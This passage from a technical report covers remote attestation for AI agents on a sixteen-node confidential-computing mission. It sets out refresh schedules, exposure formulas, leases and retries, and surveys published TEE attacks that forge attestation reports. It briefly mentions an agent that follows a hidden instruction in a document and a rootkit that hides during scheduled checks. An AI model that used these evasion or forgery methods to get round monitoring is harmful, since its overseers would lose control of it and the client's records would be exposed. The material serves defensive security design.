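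**The client** avoids these risks by running the verifier itself, but it must then collect reference values, follow security announcements and keep the verifier available for 72 hours. It still needs the manufacturers' online services. If the client rents a machine for the verifier, it should choose a different provider or run the verifier in a TEE and check that TEE first.

**An outside auditor** is useful if several parties need the same answer. A hospital, its insurer and a regulator may all want to know how a mission handled patient records without relying on the client's word. But they have to trust the auditor's competence and independence, and the auditor sees details of every node's hardware and software.

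The client can choose more than one. Spina and colleagues note that a single round of evidence can serve readers with different policies. In the sixteen-node mission, the client could run its own verifier outside the data centre and base its decision to release keys only on that verifier's results. It could also send the raw bundles to an auditor, who could repeat the checks later without being able to delay the mission.

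## Repeating attestation during a mission

Once the verifier has accepted a complete bundle, the agents begin 72 hours of work. During that time the client can ask for a refresh, in which a node that has already passed produces new evidence for the verifier to check. How often a refresh is worth doing depends partly on what new evidence can reveal.

### What a second report can show

Suppose a node passes attestation at 09:00 and the verifier sends it a new nonce at 19:00. A valid reply shows that the TEE is still running and still has the private key it generated at start-up. The verifier applies its policy as of 19:00, so it can reject firmware that Intel declared out of date at noon. The reply also includes any runtime evidence recorded since the morning.

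The verifier can compare the new evidence with the old:

| Item | What a change since the last report means |
|---|---|
| Node's public key | The virtual machine restarted, or a different one answered |
| Processor's chip identifier | The reply came from a different processor |
| Firmware versions | The operator updated the firmware or went back to an older version |
| GPU's device certificate | The operator replaced the GPU |
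| Runtime registers | Software on the node recorded a new event, which the log should explain |

This comparison can miss a GPU reset. A GPU derives its attestation key from its fused secret and firmware measurements, as Gu and colleagues describe, so it should have the same key after restarting with the same firmware. The client has to rely on the software in the virtual machine to detect that its session with the GPU has broken.

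An ordinary TDX report also contains nothing about the operator's hypervisor. The design in *Proof of Cloud* ties the virtual machine's report to measurements of the host's firmware and hypervisor, so a later attestation can also reveal whether either has changed.

Birkholz and colleagues point out that a value in a report can be much older than the report's signature. The launch measurement is an extreme case, because it always dates from start-up.

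A refresh therefore can't reveal a change that leaves no trace in the evidence, such as the one in the earlier attack on the document reader. Mihalcea would like the relying party to be able to check that every configuration change followed an accepted policy, but knows of no current system that allows this.

### Three ways to prove that evidence is new

RFC 9334 describes three ways to show when a node produced its evidence: nonces, timestamps and epoch identifiers.

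**Nonces** need no shared clock. They show only that the node signed its report after the verifier sent the nonce, so the verifier needs a deadline for replies. The verifier also has to store each nonce until the reply arrives, and each refresh takes a round trip, but neither is a burden with sixteen nodes.

**Timestamps** avoid the round trip, because a node can send signed, timestamped evidence without being asked. The verifier checks that the evidence is below a maximum age, which has to allow for differences between the two clocks. Anyone can replay the evidence until it reaches that age. The node's clock must also be trustworthy, and Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs can get the time only from an outside source.

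In the mission, "outside" means the operator. At noon, the operator could set a node's clock to 13:00 and collect a clean report. It could then let an intruder into the node at 12:05 and hand over the report at about 13:00, when its timestamp would look current.

**Epoch identifiers** are values that a distributor sends to all participants at intervals. Each node puts the latest identifier in its evidence, and the verifier checks that the identifier is current. This suits large networks because only the distributor needs a clock, and the verifier stores the same amount of data however many nodes there are.

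Messages take time to arrive, so a verifier usually accepts a few recent epoch identifiers as well as the current one. If each epoch lasts ten minutes and the verifier also accepts the previous epoch's identifier, a report could be nearly twenty minutes old when it passes.

An attacker who can forge epoch identifiers could keep every participant in the same epoch indefinitely. Signatures prevent this, and numbering reveals missing or reordered messages. But according to Birkholz and colleagues, these measures don't stop an attacker who delays the messages, which the operator could do because it controls the data centre's network.

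The bundle's nonce N is similar to an epoch identifier, since all sixteen nodes use the same one. But the client's verifier itself sends N, accepts one reply from each node and closes the round after a few seconds. This is the better choice for the mission because the client doesn't have to rely on the operator's clock or a separate distributor.

An IETF working group is standardising the alternative. In *Epoch Markers*, Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026) define several formats for these identifiers, including timestamps, counters and random values. They call the distributor the "Epoch Bell".

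One format, the epoclet, is meant for verification services that run on several servers. With ordinary nonces, a reply may reach a server that didn't send the nonce and doesn't recognise it. An epoclet contains the time and an authentication code made with a key that all the servers share, so any of them can check it as long as their clocks agree. It takes up at most 64 bytes, so it fits in the 64-byte free field in Intel's and AMD's reports. In the mission that field already holds a hash of several values, so the node would have to add the epoclet to the hashed values and also send the epoclet separately.

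### How long other machines go on trusting a compromised node

Suppose an attacker takes over a node in a way that the next round of evidence will reveal. Four times determine how long other machines go on accepting the node:

- T, the refresh interval, is the time from one nonce to the next.
- d, the appraisal delay, is the longest time from sending a nonce to reaching a verdict.
- L, the result lifetime, is how long a passing result remains valid after the verifier issues it.
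- r, the withdrawal delay, is the time from a failing verdict until every relying party has stopped accepting the old result.

In the worst case, the attack comes just after the node has signed its evidence:

1. At time 0, the verifier sends a nonce. The node signs clean evidence immediately, and the attacker takes over a moment later.
2. By time d, the verifier has issued a passing result, which is valid until d + L at the latest.
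3. At time T, the verifier sends the next nonce. By T + d, it has rejected the new evidence or the reply is overdue.
4. By T + d + r, every relying party has learned of the failure.

Other machines stop accepting the node when the old result expires or when they learn of the failure, whichever comes first:

exposure ≤ min(d + L, T + d + r)

The table uses a d of 10 seconds. Without withdrawal, an old result stays valid until it expires.

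| T | L | r | d + L | T + d + r | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 60 min | No withdrawal | 60 min 10 s | No limit | 60 min 10 s |
| 1 min | 60 min | No withdrawal | 60 min 10 s | No limit | 60 min 10 s |
| 10 min | 60 min | 20 s | 60 min 10 s | 10 min 30 s | 10 min 30 s |
| 1 min | 60 min | 20 s | 60 min 10 s | 1 min 30 s | 1 min 30 s |
| 10 min | 15 min | No withdrawal | 15 min 10 s | No limit | 15 min 10 s |

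The first two rows show why more frequent checks don't help while old results stay valid. Checking ten times as often lets the client learn of the break-in sooner, but the other nodes still have a result that is valid for an hour, so they keep sending data to the attacker.

L can't be much shorter than T. If results lasted five minutes and refreshes came every ten, healthy nodes would be without a valid result half the time. The client should make L slightly longer than T, so a node that misses a round because of a network fault has time to retry.

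The withdrawal limit works only if the withdrawal notice arrives. An operator that has helped an attacker into a node would want to block the notice, and it can do so inside the data centre. The client should therefore rely only on the d + L limit for traffic between nodes. But the client's key server is outside the data centre and can get verdicts directly from the client's verifier, so r is close to zero for decisions about releasing keys.

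Even the d + L limit requires nodes to know when a result has expired, and an operator who controls a node's clock can slow that clock. To avoid relying on its clock, a node can send its own nonce to the client's verifier and ask whether the other node still passes attestation. Spina and colleagues include this query in their protocol, and the signed reply contains the nonce. If the operator blocks the exchange, the node gets no answer and refuses the connection.

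Two common shortcuts make the exposure longer than the formula gives. A server might issue a one-hour certificate based on an attestation result that expires in a minute, so the node stays accepted for an extra 59 minutes. A certificate should therefore expire no later than the result behind it. A program might also check the result only when it opens a connection, although an agent's connections can stay open for hours. Birkholz and colleagues warn relying parties not to use a result after it stops being fresh, and describe checking its expiry when an operation takes place as well as when the connection opens.

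The formula gives the worst case. If attacks come at random times, the average wait until the next nonce is T/2, or five minutes in the example. That may be short enough to limit an attacker who copies records over several hours, but not one who steals them quickly. The attacks that Li and colleagues tested against their monitor probably finished in about half a second.

### The load of frequent refreshes

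Refreshing attestation every ten minutes for 72 hours takes 432 rounds. With 16 virtual machines and 128 GPUs, that comes to 6,912 processor reports and 55,296 GPU reports, or 62,208 in total. On average, the verifier has to check one report about every four seconds.

Published timings suggest that this is easily manageable:

| Step | Hardware | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exchange, from collecting evidence to receiving a result | Intel TDX and one NVIDIA H200 | 1.16 s | *EnclaveX* (2026) |
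| TDX attestation | Virtual machine on Google Cloud | About 0.05 s | *Proof of Cloud* |
| TDX attestation | Local server | About 1.1 s | *Proof of Cloud* |
| Signed report from a TPM chip | Single-tenant server | About 0.55 s | *Proof of Cloud* |
| Signed report from a virtual TPM | Cloud virtual machine | About 0.3 s | *Proof of Cloud* |
| Checking AMD SEV-SNP evidence | Verification server | About 1 ms | *CCxTrust* (2024) |

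*EnclaveX* describes a system for running AI models in confidential virtual machines with GPUs. Its figure is the mean of 100 runs and is probably too low for the mission. The verifier ran on the same physical machine as the node, with Intel's certificates already downloaded. The test also skipped Intel's check of the processor's report, because the hardware was a pre-production model, and ignored any GPU measurements the software didn't recognise.

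The two TDX timings from *Proof of Cloud* differ by a factor of about 20. The paper suggests caching or other differences in host setup as the cause. A client should therefore measure how long reports take on the machines it plans to rent.

Markus Rudy's test suggests that producing an Intel report takes longer than checking it. He measured 140 milliseconds for AMD, including connection setup, so producing a SEV-SNP report took at most that long.

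*CCxTrust*, which combines TEEs with TPMs, reports that one attestation service handled more than 10,000 nodes with no request taking over 1.2 seconds. The paper gives 300 milliseconds for checking a TPM's evidence, but this is probably a misprint for 300 microseconds, because the paper also reports that the average check took under 0.3 milliseconds and that SEV-SNP checks took longer than TPM checks.

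GPU timings are harder to apply, because *EnclaveX* used one GPU and didn't time it separately. If a node with eight GPUs repeated the whole exchange for each one in turn, it would need about nine seconds, or 1.5% of a ten-minute interval. The agents may be able to keep working in the meantime.

Every GPU check also involves NVIDIA's online services. One revocation query and two reference file downloads per GPU would add up to 384 requests a round, or nearly 166,000 over the mission. The verifier can download each reference file once and reuse it for every GPU with the same driver and firmware. It can also reuse revocation responses, but it would then take longer to detect newly revoked keys.

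At ten-minute intervals, none of these steps limits the rate. If the client wanted a round every few seconds, the first limit would probably be producing the reports on an Intel node and calling NVIDIA on the verifier's side.

Checking the software more thoroughly can take much longer. At Omega's 15.6 seconds per model, hashing every model again in each round would be slow. Spina and colleagues avoid hashing large weight files separately by using encryption that detects tampering, so the node checks the weights as it decrypts them. This shows that the node loaded the right weights, but a refresh doesn't check whether they have changed in memory since then.

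### Rules for a regular interval

The MITRE draft by Spina and colleagues includes a policy for refresh intervals. It doesn't recommend a specific interval, but it sets these rules:

- The client can configure the interval, and each node publishes the interval it uses.
- A statement that a node complies with some requirement should last about as long as the interval.
- Any failure immediately cancels all such statements about the node, however long they had left.
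- The time limit after which a silent node counts as failed should be twice the interval.
- An authorised party can request a check at any time, with the same evidence and rules as a scheduled one.

The matching lifetimes and immediate cancellation address both parts of the exposure formula, but the silence limit weakens the result. With a ten-minute interval, an attacker who blocks the node's reports instead of letting them fail can stay trusted for about twenty minutes after the last good report. A verifier that sends nonces with a ten-second deadline would detect the silence much sooner, but it would also detect every brief network fault.

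A regular timetable also helps an intruder who can hide during checks. Suppose a rootkit restores the kernel's tables for one minute around each round, and the client runs six rounds an hour. The rootkit is active for 54 minutes of every hour, but the scheduled kernel checks always find clean tables. One extra check at a random time each hour would have a 90% chance of catching it. The scheduled rounds should continue, because they limit how long an intruder who doesn't hide can stay.

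### Checks triggered by events

Agents can change between scheduled rounds. Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication*, observe that an agent's model, tools and policies may change while its connections stay open. They set out two requirements:

- Before a high-impact operation, the other party must be able to get fresh evidence tied to the existing connection. The evidence has to cover both the platform and the agent's current state.
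- The method should be lightweight and shouldn't necessarily require a full new TLS handshake.

Their draft expired on 17 May 2026, but both requirements appear in Mihalcea's use-case document for SEAT, the IETF group working on attested connections. The document includes them in a section on "operation-triggered attestation" and cites the expired draft for details. This section covers application services in general, with AI agents as an example. It calls for evidence of enabled capabilities, policy settings and permissions, but no longer lists the platform or the model. A client who wants evidence about those should ask for it explicitly.

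The document sets goals for a protocol but doesn't specify how to meet them, so it doesn't yet give the client anything to install. According to the document, even frequent attestation can shorten the exposure but can't remove it.

Three kinds of event are worth a check in the mission.

When a node loads a new model or tool, its loader can hash the file, add the hash to a runtime register and block the agent until the verifier approves the change. But the node has to start this check, and a compromised loader could skip it, so the scheduled attestation rounds are still necessary.

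After a firmware advisory, the verifier starts the check. It can identify the affected nodes without contacting them, by applying the new minimum versions to the reports it received in the last round. It needs new reports only to confirm that the operator has installed the update or hasn't gone back to older firmware since that round.

**A high-impact action** can trigger a new attestation check. The party asked to perform the action starts the check, so a compromised node can't avoid it. For example, when a worker requests the key to the next batch of records, the client's key server can require new evidence before releasing it. The wait is probably between one and ten seconds, depending on how the node handles its eight GPUs. That is acceptable for a batch of records but not for every tool call.

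Even a check immediately before an action wouldn't have stopped the worker that followed the hidden instruction in the referral letter.

### Check-in times in the AIGA draft

Aylward (2026), in *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)*, proposes specific intervals. The draft describes a system in which regional authorities certify AI agents and can shut them down. Agents check in with an authority, which replies with a "liveness token", a short-lived signed attestation result. How often an agent has to check in depends on its risk tier:

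| Tier | Examples | Check-in | Check-ins in 72 hours | Time allowed offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, minimal | Chatbots, filters | Every 24 hours | 3 | Unlimited |
| T1, low | Coding assistants | Every hour | 72 | Unlimited |
| T2, medium | Trading bots, vehicles | Every 5 minutes | 864 | 1 hour, using cached approvals |
| T3, high | Critical infrastructure | Continuous | Not stated | 5 minutes, then restricted operation |
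| T4, restricted | Weapons | Real-time | Not stated | None |

These figures have no official standing. AIGA is an individual submission to the IETF, and this version expired on 30 July 2026. Mihalcea's document does cite it as a use case, in which a governance body checks agents for harmful behaviour. Aylward calls the table illustrative and adjustable, and doesn't derive the intervals from measurements.

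The exposure formula shows that the offline allowances can extend exposure beyond the check-in interval. A T2 agent checks in every five minutes but can work offline for an hour. An attacker who takes over the agent's host can cut its connection to the authority, and the agent can then keep using cached approvals for the rest of the hour. For those actions, the limit is an hour rather than five minutes. A T1 agent can stay offline indefinitely, so its hourly check-in sets no limit.

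The draft is also unclear about what a check-in proves. It describes a check-in in one place as submitting attestation evidence, but the check-in message it defines contains only a counter, a new public key, status fields and an audit summary. The kernel's attestation appears in the opening handshake. If an agent sends only the listed fields, the authority receives the software's report of its own status at each check-in, but no new hardware report.

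"Continuous" attestation could mean continuous monitoring by software, with a hardware report from time to time. It can't mean an unbroken stream of hardware reports, at least on servers where each one takes a second to produce.

### A schedule for the sixteen nodes

The client could combine regular rounds with triggered checks:

| Check | When | Number in 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled round of all nodes | Every 10 minutes | 432 rounds |
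| Unannounced round of all nodes | Once an hour, at a random time | 72 rounds |
| One node, before it gets a new batch key | Every 30 minutes for each of ten workers | 1,440 appraisals |
| One node, after it loads a new model or tool | As needed | Depends on the agents |
| Stored reports, against new firmware rules | After an advisory | Usually none |

Without the last two rows, the total is 85,536 reports, or about one every three seconds. The client would also shorten the lifetime of results and node certificates from an hour to 15 minutes. If the operator blocked every withdrawal notice, the other nodes would stop accepting a detectably compromised node within 15 minutes and 10 seconds, provided they could tell when results expired.

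The limit on new keys would be much tighter. A worker whose evidence revealed the attack would get no further batches, unless the attacker struck in the seconds between the report and the release of the key. It would still have the batch it had already unlocked. With half an hour's work in each batch, that could be a lot of records, so the client might prefer ten-minute batches. That would triple the number of batch-key checks to 4,320 and bring the total to about 111,000 reports, still fewer than one every two seconds.

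## What to do when a machine fails or misses a check

With a check every ten minutes for three days, a node will almost certainly fail or miss one. The other nodes see only that it has no current passing result, which can happen for four very different reasons. A hash in the evidence may not match any reference value. The software may be right but the firmware older than the verifier's minimum, perhaps because of an advisory published that morning. The network may have lost the nonce or the reply. Or the verifier may be down, in which case all sixteen nodes' passing results will expire together.

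The MITRE draft by Spina and colleagues has a verdict matrix that handles some of these events bluntly. Its platform layer has no "alert" verdict, so Spina and colleagues fail a node with outdated firmware exactly as they fail one with an altered image. The matrix has no entry for an unavailable verifier. The sixteen-node client could respond as follows:

| Event | Verdict in the MITRE draft | First response | If it continues |
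|---|---|---|---|
| Changed measurement | Fail | Stop releasing keys and isolate the node | Restart its work on another node |
| Outdated firmware | Fail | Restrict the node to the batch it already has | Stop releasing keys and replace the node when the grace period ends |
| Lost message | Fail after two intervals | Hold new keys and retry | Isolate the node and restart its work elsewhere |
| Unavailable verifier | None | Hold new keys and switch to a second verifier | Pause the mission when existing results expire |

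The draft fixes how the matrix combines verdicts, so a client who wants a grace period for firmware has to build it into the minimum version, by accepting the old version until a set time. The IETF's *Attestation Results* (2026), a draft format for verdicts, is more flexible because a verifier rates several claims about a node separately, each as affirming, warning, contraindicated or none. The verifier could affirm the software and give a warning about the firmware, and the key server could then apply the restriction in the table.

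An attacker who expects the next report to fail can block it, so a missing report has to lead to the same result as a failed one, only slightly later. The operator can also imitate a verifier outage by cutting the data centre's connection to the verifier. The client can distinguish this from a real outage by contacting the verifier from somewhere else, but it should withhold new keys in both cases.

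A second verifier helps with real outages. The draft *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the Trusted Platform Module, describes several verifiers sharing work through a load balancer, which it warns can become a single point of failure. With only sixteen nodes, the client can avoid this by giving each node both verifiers' addresses. Both verifiers need the same reference values, or one could fail a node that the other passes. They should also keep copies of the manufacturers' certificates and reference files in case the manufacturers' services go offline.

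### What withdrawing trust can and can't do

After a node fails a check, the client's key server stops sending it keys, and the client's certificate issuer stops renewing its certificate. Other nodes close their connections to it once they receive notice of the failure. In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud*, a 2019 paper on servers with TPMs, Keylime detected a policy violation in under a second. Cutting the compromised server's encrypted connections to the others took about three seconds in total.

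Revoking a node's keys stops it only if it has to ask for a key each time it needs one, so Spina and colleagues' claim that revocation makes a node effectively inert doesn't always hold. A worker in the mission keeps its current batch key and the records it has decrypted in memory, and revoking its keys erases neither. An instruction to delete them works only if the node's software still behaves as intended. Re-encrypting the batch doesn't help either, because the operator may have kept the old encrypted copy.

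Withdrawal also can't undo what the node has already told others:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Worker 7 passes a check. |
| 10:02 | An attacker takes it over. |
| 10:04 | It sends the orchestrator a false summary. |
| 10:06 | The orchestrator gives workers 3 and 9 new tasks based on the summary. |
| 10:08 | Worker 9 sends a query to an outside service. |
| 10:10 | Worker 7 fails its next check and loses access to keys. |

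The orchestrator and workers 3 and 9 still pass every check, because their software hasn't changed. To repair the damage, the client needs a log of which agent read which message. It can then discard everything worker 7 sent after 10:00, find the work that depended on it, and restart the affected agents from earlier saved states. If the failed check doesn't show when the attack began, the client may have to go back further. The query to the outside service can't be recalled. Before taking actions like that, the orchestrator could wait until every node that contributed has passed another check, which would delay each action by up to about ten minutes.

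### Short leases

The operator can block a withdrawal notice, so the usual remedy is a lease, a permission that expires at a set time unless it is renewed. The mission's 15-minute results and certificates are leases. When the verifier stops renewing them, they expire and the other nodes stop accepting the failed node, even without receiving a notice.

The cost is that a healthy node also loses its permission if nobody can renew it. With a check every ten minutes and ten seconds for each verdict, the choice looks like this:

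| Lease | Longest exposure if the operator blocks notices | Verifier outage that healthy nodes can always survive |
|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 15 min 10 s | Just under 5 min |
| 20 min | 20 min 10 s | Just under 10 min |
| 30 min | 30 min 10 s | Just under 20 min |
| 60 min | 60 min 10 s | Just under 50 min |

Spina and colleagues recommend that credentials last no more than two or three times the checking interval, or 20 to 30 minutes here. The mission's 15-minute limit is stricter, which makes sense for confidential records if the client has a second verifier. Without one, restarting the only verifier could take longer than the five minutes between a missed check and the credentials expiring, which would stop the whole mission.

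### False alarms and retries

Suppose each check of a healthy node has a 0.1% chance of failing for a harmless reason, such as a dropped message. Checking 16 nodes in each of 432 rounds makes 6,912 checks, so the client should expect about 7 false failures in 72 hours. The chance of having none is about 0.1%, so a client who stopped everything at the first failure would almost never finish the mission.

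More frequent checks produce more false failures. Elsewhere in their draft, Spina and colleagues recommend checking runtime evidence every 60 seconds by default, which would produce about 69 false failures at the same error rate.

The obvious remedy is to declare a failure only after k attempts in a row have failed. If each attempt fails by chance with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of false failures in N checks is:

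N × p^k

To keep the chance of a false failure in a mission at or below a target F, the client needs k attempts, where k ≥ ln(F/N) / ln(p). For at most one false failure in 100 missions, F is 0.01 and the formula gives a minimum of 1.95, so two attempts are enough.

Retries also give an attacker more time. If the client waits w between attempts, the withdrawal limit from the exposure formula becomes:

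T + d + (k − 1)(w + d) + r

The table uses a ten-minute interval (T), ten seconds to reach a verdict (d), 20 seconds between attempts (w) and 20 seconds to withdraw trust (r):

| Failed attempts needed | Expected false failures in 72 hours | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 10 min 30 s |
| 2 | 0.007 | 11 min |
| 3 | 0.000007 | 11 min 30 s |

Real faults often aren't independent, because whatever delayed the first message may still be there 20 seconds later. If half the retries after a false failure also failed, two attempts would leave about 3.5 false failures and three would leave 1.7. Three attempts would be a reasonable starting point, and the client could lengthen the wait between attempts if a trial run showed longer faults. Waiting for the next scheduled round instead of retrying would add ten minutes to the exposure.

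The key server should withhold new keys from a node as soon as it misses a reply. A compromised node then gets no extra batches from the retries, and each attempt delays a healthy node by only about half a minute.

This rule applies to missing replies. If a node returns validly signed evidence with the wrong contents, the failure should stand, since a second attempt would give a rootkit time to restore the kernel's tables. If the verifier may have made a mistake, the client can have the second verifier check the same evidence. The Trusted Computing Group suggests running the same appraisal on several verifiers and requiring a certain number to agree.

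Another approach is to make false alarms less harmful. In *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026), a compromised verifier can mark a healthy vehicle controller as failed, but the controller only reboots, and does so at a "safe" time. The mission can stop a worker without waiting for a safe time, because it loses only the work since the worker's last save.

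### A security update during the mission

Retries don't help if the verifier's reference values are out of date, because every attempt gives the same result. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a paper on attesting applications, cites an experiment by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating-system updates caused false failures in Keylime. An automatic update could make all sixteen nodes fail attestation within minutes. The client should turn off automatic updates in its images and approve the new hashes before installing any update.

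What an update changes in the evidence depends on the component:

| Update | Change in the evidence | Does the node restart? |
|---|---|---|
| AMD firmware, installed while virtual machines run | New version numbers, and a signature from a different key | No |
| Intel TDX Module | New hash of the module | Depends on how the operator installs it |
| Firmware that requires the host to restart | New version numbers | Yes |
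| Program inside the virtual machine | New entry in the IMA log | Not necessarily |
| Virtual machine's launch image | New launch measurement | Yes |

A restarted node has lost its keys and memory, and Spina and colleagues give it none of the trust it had before. The client can keep the mission running by replacing the nodes one at a time:

1. Add the new reference values to the verifier, and keep the old ones for now.
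2. Start a spare node with the updated software, and check it fully.
3. Sign a new membership list that includes the spare.
4. Stop giving the old node work, and let it save its agents' state.
5. Load that state on the spare, then withdraw the old node's certificate and remove it from the list.
6. Update the old machine and use it as the next spare.
7. After the last replacement, remove the old reference values.

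At ten minutes per node, this takes 2 hours 40 minutes, and the unpatched nodes remain vulnerable until their turn. Replacing four at a time would take 40 minutes but would need four spares. If the client forgot the last step, the operator could still start the old image and pass the check.

Spina and colleagues likewise recommend redeploying a node that fails a check instead of repairing it. They want fleets to automate recovery, with human approval depending on how serious the failure is. The mission could replace a silent node automatically, but if a node's measurement has changed, someone should investigate before replacing it, because the replacement might open the same malicious document.

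### Protecting saved state against rollback

The old node saves its agents' state as an encrypted file on the operator's storage. As with the client's records, encryption doesn't stop the operator from supplying an older copy. If a policy allows an agent to make one purchase, restoring the state from before the purchase would let the agent buy again.

The client's key server can prevent this by remembering which version is current:

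1. The node writes its new state to storage as version c, without deleting version c − 1.
2. It sends c and a hash of the encrypted file to the key server.
3. The key server records them, provided that c is one higher than the last version, and confirms.
4. Only then does the agent take any action that depends on the new state.
5. After a restart, the replacement passes attestation, receives the decryption key and the recorded hash, and rejects any other file.

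If the node crashes before the key server records the new version, the replacement starts from the previous version, and no action that depends on the new version has happened yet. An action may still happen twice if the node crashes after taking it but before saving the result. The agent can attach a unique number to each purchase so that the seller can reject a repeat.

The client sometimes needs to restore an older version, for example to undo worker 7's influence. The key server therefore has to let the client, but not the operator or a node, mark that version as current.

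### Nodes that lose contact

A node that loses contact with the verifier can finish the batch it has already unlocked and store its evidence locally. It should take no high-impact actions, and when its lease ends it should stop and delete its keys. A compromised node may ignore these rules, but it can't get another batch.

Condrey (2026), in *A TEE-Based Architecture for Confidential and Dependable Process Attestation in Authorship Verification*, studied how continuous evidence collection copes with interruptions. The system collects evidence that a person typed a document and doesn't attest AI agents. It uses a small program in an Intel SGX enclave on a computer controlled by the writer, who may want to cheat. Every 30 seconds the enclave signs a checkpoint that includes a hash of the previous one and saves its encrypted state to disk.

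The failure model has four states:

| State | What has happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The enclave is running and connected | Collected and sent |
| Degraded | The network is down | Collected and stored for later |
| Recovering | The enclave crashed and is restarting from its saved state | None |
| Failed | The enclave crashed and can't safely use its saved state | None until a new session starts |

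A machine that crashes while the network is down goes straight to the failed state, because its owner could supply an old copy of its saved data. Some platforms have hardware counters that reveal when a copy is old. On the others, Condrey uses a nonce from the verifier, but the owner could still supply an earlier copy from the same period.

Availability is the share of time spent in the active and degraded states. If crashes are rare, it is roughly μ / (μ + λ), where λ is the crash rate and μ is the recovery rate. The simulation used one crash per 1,000 hours and a one-second recovery, so the formula gives about 99.99997%. The paper reports 99.95% and says this matches its formula to within 0.01%. But over the 10,000 simulated hours, 99.95% availability means five hours without evidence, while ten one-second recoveries take ten seconds in total. The availability figures contain an error of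 that size somewhere, so they aren't a sound basis for planning.

The simulation also treats crashes as random, although the computer's owner can cause them at will. The paper's worst-case formula subtracts up to 30 seconds of evidence per crash. By that formula, an owner who crashed the computer every 30 seconds could leave a 72-hour mission with no evidence.

In a test on one Intel server, an enclave took 148 milliseconds on average to recover from its saved state, and 1.87 seconds to restart without it. The enclave contained only about 3,500 lines of code, so a confidential virtual machine that has to reload a model onto eight GPUs would take much longer.

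After a crash, the enclave adds a recovery marker that records the length of the gap and continues the chain of hashes from the last saved checkpoint. Nobody can later hide the gap or replace the earlier checkpoints without breaking the chain. Those checkpoints remain authentic, but Condrey warns that a single gap can reduce the value of all of them as evidence, because they are meant to show one continuous process. The verifier lowers its rating according to the length of the gap. For time spent offline, the rating is:

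1 − α × Δt / Tmax

Here Δt is the time since the last verified checkpoint, and the paper gives no values for the settings α and Tmax. If α = 1 and Tmax = 60 minutes, 15 minutes offline would give a rating of 0.75. The rating is a policy score, not a 75% chance that the evidence is true.

In the mission, a gap weakens earlier evidence less. A report that passed at 09:50 is still evidence for that time, whatever happens at 10:00. If the node returns with the same public key and a log that continues from its old register values, the client can check what the log recorded while the node was offline. If the node restarted, its memory and keys are gone, and the client may have no evidence for the period since the last report it received. The client should then treat any messages the node sent during that period as it treated worker 7's.

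## Attacks on the hardware and on the attestation keys

Retries, leases and withdrawn keys help only when a check fails, so they don't protect against an attacker who can forge reports that pass. Attestation rules out such forgery only while three assumptions hold. The chips must keep their signing keys secret, because anyone with a copy can sign a report about any software. The firmware must measure software correctly and keep the hypervisor out of protected memory. The computer itself must be free of physical tampering, such as a device placed between the processor and its memory.

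*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) argues that forging a valid attestation takes cutting-edge expertise in hardware security. That expertise is needed more for discovering these attacks than for repeating them. TEE.fail is a 2025 attack on Intel and AMD servers, and according to a notice on Intel's support forum, the researchers who developed it built a bot that signs fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) published the circuit diagrams and firmware for an attack device that costs $159 in parts.

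### Secrets read, software altered, reports forged

Some attacks only read data, but when the records are confidential, that is already the loss the client fears. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) leaked kernel memory, cryptographic keys and user passwords from virtual machines protected by AMD SEV-SNP. A notice from AMD describes PowerHooK, which recovers parts of an encryption key from the processor's power readings. Neither attack requires a change to the victim's software, so the attestation report stays the same.

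Other attacks alter what a running virtual machine does. StackWarp, from the CISPA research centre in Germany, lets someone who controls an AMD host run malicious code inside a confidential virtual machine, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* (2026). The launch measurement still matches after the attack.

Google found that AMD's processors used an insecure hash when they checked signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. Unmitigated Risk says an attacker could therefore load malicious microcode under SEV-SNP. The launch measurement covers the virtual machine's software but not the microcode.

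An attacker can also get a genuine chip to sign a false measurement. BadRAM did this on AMD servers in 2024 with about $10 of equipment, as Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) reports. DDRop did the same on Intel TDX. De Meulemeester and colleagues started their own backdoored virtual machine, and the processor signed a report with the measurement of a legitimate workload.

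They also switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, read its memory and restored the original setting, without changing its attestation status. A verifier that read the debug flag before and after would have found nothing wrong. This attack works against TDX's default memory protection. A stronger mode prevents it, but doesn't prevent attackers from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine.

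On AMD processors, software alone has been enough to forge attestation reports. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack gives a malicious host full access to a protected virtual machine's memory and works every time. The project's website, XCA, describes another attack, BreakFAST, that also forged reports. A third, Staleus, broke SEV-SNP through a different flaw. XCA's *Mior* (2026) followed, and it can read and change protected memory and forge reports. All four corrupt the connections inside the chip, but the first three have different root causes, so fixing one doesn't necessarily stop the others.

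The most flexible forgeries use a stolen key, because the attacker no longer needs the original machine. WireTap extracted an attestation key from Intel SGX. TEE.fail extended the work to newer servers and to TDX. It also used stolen keys to run GPU workloads outside any TEE while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the root seed behind AMD's signing keys from EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Anyone with the seed can calculate the key for any firmware version, so a chip running outdated firmware can pass as patched.

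### The main results from 2024 to 2026

| Attack | Products | Access and stated cost | What the researchers obtained | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access, or administrator access in some cases; about $10 | False reports and backdoors in virtual machines | Yes |
| Microcode signature flaw, February 2025 | AMD SEV-SNP | Administrator control of the host | Ability to load malicious microcode | Yes |
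| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access; under €50 | Access to protected memory | No |
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX on DDR4 memory | Physical access; under $1,000 | Attestation key and forged reports | No |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, on DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the host; under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and secret keys from AMD virtual machines | No |
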